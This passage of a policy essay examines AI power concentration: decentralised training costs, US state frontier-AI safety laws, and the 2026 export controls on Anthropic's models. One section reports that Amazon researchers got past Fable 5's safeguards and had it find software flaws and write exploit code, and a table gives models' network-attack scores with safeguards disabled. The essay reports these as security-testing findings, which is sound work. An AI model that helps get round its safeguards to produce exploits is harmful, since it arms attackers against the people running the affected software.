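The remaining remedy is to pool existing computers. Li, Jin and colleagues argue in *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026) that blockchains could help distribute training across a network, for instance by paying contributors. They concede that using a blockchain "does not guarantee decentralization", which depends on how people design and govern the system.

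The main technical problem is communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and shares its proposed changes to the model with the others, usually after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 144 gigabytes. Sending it takes about three seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a speed found inside data centres, and nearly two minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need more than three hours for each step, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

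In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces this problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before sharing the combined change. If a step takes ten seconds and the sites share after every 500 steps, they train for 83 minutes between exchanges. A two-minute transfer is then a minor delay, and compressing the changes a hundredfold would make even the home connection fast enough.

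In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used these methods to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. One of the largest models trained this way so far is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Contributors on a blockchain network trained it over the internet in 2026 on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

By a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. A developer that ran 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶, some 700 times as many. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Decentralised training has produced models of moderate size, which is more than the other two remedies have done for AI, but a frontier developer can still use hundreds of times as much computation.

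Memory is another barrier for small contributors. With DiLoCo, every site must store the whole model and the extra values that training tracks, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs 1.15 terabytes, or a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, costing several hundred thousand dollars. The contributors to a large model are thus more likely to be small companies than households. Several homes could split one copy, but they would have to exchange data during every training step, which would bring back the delay that DiLoCo is meant to reduce.

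Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback, suits scattered computers better. Much of the work is generating attempts, which each site can send back as text, though it still has to download the updated model periodically. Prime Intellect trained the 32-billion-parameter INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025. But the leaders can use the same methods to combine their own distant data centres into one training run, so better decentralised training won't necessarily narrow their lead.

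## State safety laws and the charge of regulatory capture

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, before any American state's safety law for frontier models took effect, so these laws can't explain that concentration. Accelerationists predict that safety laws will add to it because only large companies can afford to comply. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that will test this prediction.

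### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small company

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $2 million a year, mostly for lawyers and testing staff. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), argued in a letter to a California senator that compliance is harder for start-ups. It wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups spend most of their money on compute and would have to hire expensive outside counsel.

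An exemption for small companies changes the arithmetic. If a law costs F a year and covers only companies with revenue above T, the burden as a share of revenue can never exceed

F / T

If a law covers only firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a yearly compliance cost of $2 million would take at most 0.4% of a covered firm's revenue, and a cost of $20 million would take at most 4%. Whether a safety law entrenches large firms therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the threshold, and much of the dispute has been about that.

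### California's SB 1047

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The June version, as described in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or similarly grave harm, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside audits would have begun in 2028. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

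Some provisions would have helped small companies. The bill proposed a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The June version also required developers and data-centre operators to publish uniform prices and banned anticompetitive discrimination between customers.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) denied that the bill spared start-ups. It pointed out that several of its companies had raised well over $100 million, but a company that raises that much may not spend it all on training one model. a16z also warned that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the bill would soon cover many more models. That is true, but the bill would still have covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million to train, and the committee noted that only the legislature could change that figure.

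The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost. In August lawmakers exempted developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. They also dropped a proposed regulatory agency and the criminal penalty for perjury that a16z had attacked.

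The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main reason, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of a16z's objection. A law written to meet Newsom's objection would have to cover small developers, which is what accelerationists fear.

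### Which companies opposed the bill

If SB 1047 had been a scheme to protect the leading developers, they should have supported it. Most of them fought it.

| Position on SB 1047 | Companies and groups |
|---|---|
| Against | OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM, a16z, Y Combinator, California Chamber of Commerce |
| Neutral | Microsoft, which preferred a national law |
| Favourable, without a formal endorsement | Anthropic, after amendments |
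| For | Elon Musk and his company xAI; the start-ups Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion |

According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI wrote that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes hostile letters from Meta and Google, and another from Y Combinator and more than 130 start-up founders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that every major AI company was either lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members don't always share their group's view. It also reports that a16z and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of "the little guy", owned stakes in OpenAI.

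A company benefits from a costly rule only if the rule hurts its rivals more. OpenAI and Google evidently didn't expect SB 1047 to do that. After OpenAI came out against the bill, a LessWrong post, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, called for retractions from people who had predicted that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly.

Anthropic's role fits the charge of regulatory capture a little better. It sent lawmakers a "support if amended" letter, according to The Nation (2024), and got many of the changes it wanted. One of them, according to Fortune, clarified that a company wouldn't be punished unless its model harmed the public. Anthropic, a leading developer, did shape the bill, but this change reduced the state's power over every covered developer and didn't raise smaller rivals' costs.

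Meta had a particular reason to object because it published open weights. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, but developers also had to take reasonable steps to stop modified versions from causing disaster, which is much harder once the weights are public. The bill might therefore have favoured closed models over open ones, even though the companies with closed models opposed it.

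Lobbying records show how companies expected a law to affect them, but those expectations can be wrong. For example, large American technology firms lobbied hard against the European Union's data protection law, and two of them then gained market share from it.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Regulators began enforcing that law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured its effect in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement began. After one week, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase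 came from vendors that handled personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

A vendor can gain share this way while losing customers. Suppose one large vendor serves 600 sites and many small ones serve 400 between them. If the large vendor loses 30 sites and the small ones lose 120, total use falls by 15%, from 1,000 sites to 850, but the large vendor's share rises from 60% to 67%.

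By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and their concentration had returned to about where they started, except in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. The study relies mainly on comparing the same sites before and after a single date, so another event that spring could explain part of the change.

The GDPR applies to companies of every size, whereas a state AI law with a $500 million threshold exempts most start-ups. But small vendors lost ground under the GDPR partly because their customers became cautious, and an exemption doesn't prevent that. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might ask for an independent safety audit because the largest developers have one. An exempt start-up would then have to pay for an audit or lose the sale. If audits become a normal condition of business contracts, the accelerationists will have been right about the effect of these laws,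 even though the laws exempted start-ups.

### What the three laws require

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July. All three build on the same template, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

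The template defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls.

| Law | Start-up that adapts someone else's model | Start-up that trains a frontier model | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
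| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nothing | Publish basic facts about each model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and report on risks from internal use; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Publish basic facts; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
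| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nothing | Similar disclosure and reporting | Similar, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

A company with twenty employees might fine-tune an open-weight model to review contracts. The model's original developer may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the definition in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), depends on the computing power that "the person has used". On the most natural reading, the contract company has used far too little to meet that definition.

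Start-ups that train their own models above the threshold are rarer. At 40% of an H100 chip's peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million if an hour costs $2. A company that can pay that can afford to publish a web page listing a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The penalty clauses in California's and New York's laws don't apply to such a start-up, because they cover only large frontier developers. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

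But the cost of reaching the threshold will fall. If chips keep getting 30% more cost-effective each year, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $10 million in ten years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. In SB 53, the legislature also found that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed". Accelerationists who expect safety rules to spread can fairly cite this finding.

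The current laws cost a company like OpenAI little. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the state's law mostly requires them to keep publishing the frameworks and to follow them. California's maximum fine is about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every ten minutes in 2026.

A challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue is the most exposed. It has to produce what the leaders already have, and in New York it must also help pay for the regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If ten developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of the challenger's revenue and a negligible share of Google's. Basing the shares on revenue would remove this problem.

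Illinois's audits may cost more, and the politics differed from those of SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law while trade groups opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that requests from Anthropic and others shaped the amendments. TechNet, a trade group, complained that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard to guide them.

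Leading companies support a rule that they helped to write, as the capture story predicts. But the rule exempts their smaller rivals, so the leading companies are more likely to benefit from having a single national standard. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create one. TechNet's complaint suggests how the rule could still entrench the leaders. Without an agreed standard for good safety work, auditors may judge other companies by the leaders' practices, and a challenger that found a cheaper method would have to persuade an auditor that it was as good.

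### Blocking rules instead of writing them

The opposite charge is that the industry gets its way mainly by preventing or weakening rules. This protects the leading companies from outside checks more than from competitors, but it still affects who holds power.

Much in the history of these laws supports the charge. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million to "address opposition concerns". The RAISE Act also required annual audits when Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the final, amended version doesn't. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the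 RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion could have brought a fine of $100 million.

Raising the threshold to $500 million also protected small companies, as a16z had said it wanted. But because the law then covered only large developers, dropping the audits and cutting the fines helped only them.

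The industry has also asked Washington to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act barely a week later. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and all three laws still stand.

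The case for a single national law is respectable, since fifty different sets of rules would be hardest on companies with few lawyers. But a company that asks for national rules may want no rules. The LessWrong post suggested testing this by asking OpenAI whether it would support SB 1047 if Congress passed the same text. Someone who wants to override state laws without replacing them would fail that test.

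AI companies have funded election campaigning on both sides of the debate over state AI laws, although the side opposed to those laws began with far more money. In August 2025 a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours national rules over state ones, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The companies' disagreement over policy weakens the stronger form of the charge, that the industry can buy the policy it wants.

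### Buterin's case for liability

D/acc supporters have no reason to oppose every safety law, and Buterin praised SB 1047, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. He rejected the claim that the bill threatened open source, because its cost thresholds were so high that even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below them. But by January 2025 he argued that the bill was "overfitted" to its time, since DeepSeek had just trained its excellent V3 model for $6 million and developers were moving costs from training to use.

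SB 53 and its successors have the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the present threshold. The newer laws count the computing power a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not what the model uses to answer questions.

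Liability needs no such threshold, because courts assess harm after it happens. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does. He thinks this would encourage tools that respond to people's wishes, and would give developers less reason to close their models or spy on customers. The usual objection is that many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that a developer's average customer can, so developers would still want to sell products that don't expose customers to lawsuits. He accepts that deployers (companies that offer AI as a service) and developers may need to be liable too.

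Buterin's approach would be a real change from the state laws. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for harm that others do with their models. But liability can also favour large firms. a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime* warns that if plaintiffs regularly won cases over misuse by customers, only "the largest players with the deepest pockets" might be left. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed under limits on liability.

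Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected cost of $10 million a year. A company with $100 billion would bear that full cost. A start-up with $20 million can lose only what it has, so its expected cost is $200,000 and it has much less reason to be careful. If the law required every developer to carry full insurance, the start-up would be careful, but a fair premium would be $10 million a year, half its assets. Making users liable, as Buterin prefers, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because business customers would want the developer to insure them.

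Buterin also admits that liability can't constrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The state laws can't constrain them either. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

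## Washington's control over models in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the federal government went much further than the states had, without any new law. In June it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models within hours and got OpenAI to hold back another. In July it considered restricting Chinese open-weight models but did not impose a ban.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

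Anthropic and the government were already fighting in court. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls that designation legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

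Buterin's point about soldiers who refuse orders also applies to a company that supplies AI to an army, but only if the army can't easily find another supplier. Adam Conner notes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Competition between developers, which accelerationists rely on to limit power, gave the Pentagon an alternative. Therefore, how much Anthropic's refusal achieved depends on what OpenAI's contract allows.

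### The June order and the export controls

In April, Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. President Trump signed an executive order in response on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for three steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
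2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The framework is voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The order sets no date for a model's public release, although some press reports described the 30 days as a delay before release. It also doesn't define a trusted partner. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a developer and the government could indefinitely restrict a model to a group they choose.

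| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some trusted partners for Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
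| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they were. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

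The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said this could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign attackers cut off from Fable 5 by the controls could still get the same capability from a Chinese developer.

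Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government offered little evidence in reply. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials relied on verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation. The head of the export control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations mentions two other explanations circulating. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. The other is that the administration was escalating the Pentagon dispute.

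Amazon's part shows how few companies are involved at this level. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and develops its own models. Amazon stood to lose money from the withdrawal, so it probably didn't intend to hurt a rival, but a less friendly company could make a similar report.

### The legal basis

Commerce cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that an export needs a licence because the item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

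Neither provision clearly covers someone in Canada who types a question into a model on an American server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Rozenshtein thinks the legal theory is plausible but strongest for a model's weights, which never left Anthropic's servers.

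Anthropic got its models back by working with the government. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models, dedicated staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

### Whether a voluntary system amounts to licensing

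OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave access to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and didn't want this to become "the long-term default". It released the model publicly thirteen days later, after the administration approved the release. Sam Altman described an approval process involving Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, among others (Quartz, 2026).

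No law made OpenAI ask for permission. Conner argues that the system is nevertheless licensing in practice, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A simple calculation shows how this pressure works. Suppose that agreeing to a request delays a release by w days, while refusing brings a probability p of a shutdown lasting d days. Each day of a sudden shutdown costs k times as much as a day of planned delay, because customers' work stops halfway. Agreeing is then cheaper if

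p > w / (k × d)

GPT-5.6's delay was 13 days and Fable 5's shutdown lasted 19. If a day of shutdown harms a developer as much as a day of delay (k = 1), the developer should agree to a delay when it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 68%. If a day of shutdown is three times as harmful (k = 3), the threshold falls to 23%. OpenAI couldn't have known these numbers on 26 June, and it kept some customers during the delay, which further reduced the harm of agreeing. The government therefore doesn't need to make explicit threats, as long as developers believe there is a fair chance it will repeat what it did on 12 June.

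People with very different politics have concluded that the arrangement amounts to licensing. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as de facto involuntary licensing and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Ordinary licensing gives applicants published criteria and usually a way to appeal. Developers can legally ignore this system, but it gives officials more freedom to treat companies differently.

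The administration could have answered this criticism in August, when it finalised the framework that the order required, but it kept the text secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but officials then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. Closed developers released stronger models that autumn, but outsiders can't tell what the government asked of them before release.

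In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out. A developer that knows how the government will test its model can prepare safeguards during training, while one that doesn't may learn only after finishing the model that officials want another month. This advantage resembles the "competitive moat" around established firms that the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warned licensing could create, although the government created it without a licensing law.

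Just Security had predicted that large developers would welcome the arrangement, because the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. That prediction was only partly right. The large companies got to see the rules, but Anthropic lost its best product for 19 days, and Altman announced GPT-5.6's limited release as "bad news". They may dislike being subject to this system and still prefer it to one that treats newcomers equally.

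### Chinese open-weight models and the July letters

The export controls worked within hours because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user. Washington has no comparable way to stop a Chinese open-weight model. On 16 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. On 23 July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, which Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe in detail:

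| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the models would have done less for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. It was clearly weaker than the American models, but it could sometimes break into a poorly defended network without help, and anyone with enough hardware would soon be able to run it.

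Washington was then weighing a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July, two days after a letter on the issue from the Little Tech Association, 25 companies and organisations published a statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories, which included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked for wider adoption of models that institutions can download and modify. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 had signed by 3 August, including venture capital firms and defence contractors.

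Some of the best-known signatories profit from open models no matter who makes them. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Their support is therefore weak evidence that open weights threaten large companies in general, but it suggests that owners of hardware and sellers of closed models have different interests.

The two leading closed developers wanted the government to have firmer powers over releases. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would press Washington for mandatory evaluations. Neither proposal would ban open weights, but, as with SB 1047, equal rules might burden open-weight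 developers more.

Washington did not ban the Chinese models. A ban would have been hard to design, because officials can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. They could have forbidden American cloud companies to host the models and American businesses to use them. Most of those businesses would then have had to choose between closed American models and open ones further behind the frontier, while foreign attackers would have kept their copies. A ban might therefore have increased the closed developers' power over American businesses without making those businesses much safer, except from hidden flaws in the Chinese models.

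Tim Scott argues that neither side of the industry questioned who owns AI. He contrasts the open-weights statement with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which employees of frontier companies asked for help to slow development. He thinks the statement would embed AI throughout the economy, while the letter would make a small circle of companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules. He is right that the open-weights campaign does not change who owns the chips and data centres. But he underrates what open weights do change, because a business running its own copy of a model could have kept working through a shutdown like June's.

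### What accelerationists and d/acc supporters can claim

Accelerationists predicted that powers justified by safety would turn into central control. In June a few officials decided who could use the best American models, based on evidence they didn't publish, and their first target was a company that the Pentagon had already tried to punish. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions. Anthropic's promise of computing power is a concession, although it is for security work. The worst abuses Conner describes, such as giving one political party early access to a model before an election, are hypothetical.

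The evidence that the government used its power to retaliate against Anthropic is weaker than the evidence that it used that power arbitrarily. The Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. But two weeks later it restricted GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI was a Pentagon supplier in good standing.

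The June events are also a problem for accelerationists. The officials who withdrew Fable 5 used export law, including a 2018 act, and belonged to an administration that promised in its own order not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Blocking every AI safety bill would not have stopped them, but a narrow law requiring published criteria, a time limit and a judge's review might have. Accelerationists can reply that such a law would make the power permanent and that a later government could widen it. That risk is real, but without such a law, the power had no published limits in 2026.

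D/acc supporters see the events of June as evidence that it matters whether a technology is closed. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the three American developers with a clear lead. Washington could shut off the most advanced American models with letters to those three companies, but a government trying to stop thousands of organisations from running their own models would have to reach all of them. Many of those organisations rent their computers, though, so letters to a handful of cloud companies would reach a large share.

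The June controls don't prove that closed models are worse overall. If Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, switching it off would have been the right response, and that would have been impossible with a published model. But the controls didn't meet Buterin's condition that an emergency pause should apply to everyone equally. They applied to one company while its competitors kept selling models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same thing.

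### Countries that depend on American models

Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global work on AI safety.

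Woodward and Rogoyski explain the episode with a theory from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a global network can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Each time a state does this, other countries look harder for alternatives. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

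Copying that solution would be much harder with AI. A navigation system has to meet a roughly fixed standard, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of frontier AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country took three years to build what the frontier requires today, the frontier would by then cost 8 to 43 times as much. They recommend more modest measures, such as negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models in reserve and sharing the cost with neighbours. They also stress that most successful hacking still exploits basic failings such as unpatched software, so a country cut off from the frontier is not immediately defenceless.

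A guarantee from Washington would be worth little if the next administration could cancel it as quickly as Commerce issued its June letter. Open-weight models are better insurance, and the strongest come from China, so American controls may push allies towards Chinese developers. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls (Graylin and Rosenwasser). But Beijing could also forbid its companies to publish their next models, for instance if someone used one of their existing models to attack Chinese interests.

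## Defensive technology and who is given it first

In June Washington decided who could use a model that was good at hacking. D/acc supporters would rather make software harder to hack, so that it matters less who has such a model, and they want similar protection against disease and false information. Some of the technology they hoped for now exists, and researchers have measured how well it works. But the strongest tools for protecting software come from closed frontier models, whose owners decide who gets access first.

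### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking with a technology compared with the cost of defending against the attack. If a defender must spend $10 to block an attack that costs $1, attackers have the advantage. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that countries get on better when defence is easy, because a country can then make itself safer without threatening its neighbours.

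Buterin thinks easy defence favours freedom partly because it gives a government less reason to watch its own people. If nobody could block an attack that kills thousands, officials would have to find the attacker beforehand, perhaps by watching everyone. They would lose their best argument for that surveillance if the attack would probably fail.

AI helps both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on how far it has progressed. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides put in more effort, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. Software flaws show why. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a and defenders with probability d, and defenders fix a fraction f of the flaws they find before anyone attacks. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers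 can use is

N × a × (1 − d × f)

For a program with 100 flaws:

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Defenders fix | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | all they find | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | all they find | 25 |
| 85% | 85% | all they find | 13 |
| 20% | 85% | all they find | 3 |
| 85% | 85% | a fifth of what they find | 71 |

The 20% and 85% are close to language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, at the start of 2025 and in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Test scores don't carry over directly to real software. Attackers and defenders with similar AI will also find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. Still, the table explains most of the dispute over who should get new tools first. Giving defenders a head start leaves only 3 usable flaws, but the benefit disappears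 if they can't fix what they find.

### Clean air and open vaccines

Clean air protects people without anyone having to identify the disease, because a filter removes a new virus just as well as a known one. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate in a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to how often clean air replaces the room's air. Going from two air changes an hour to eight therefore cuts the amount to a quarter.

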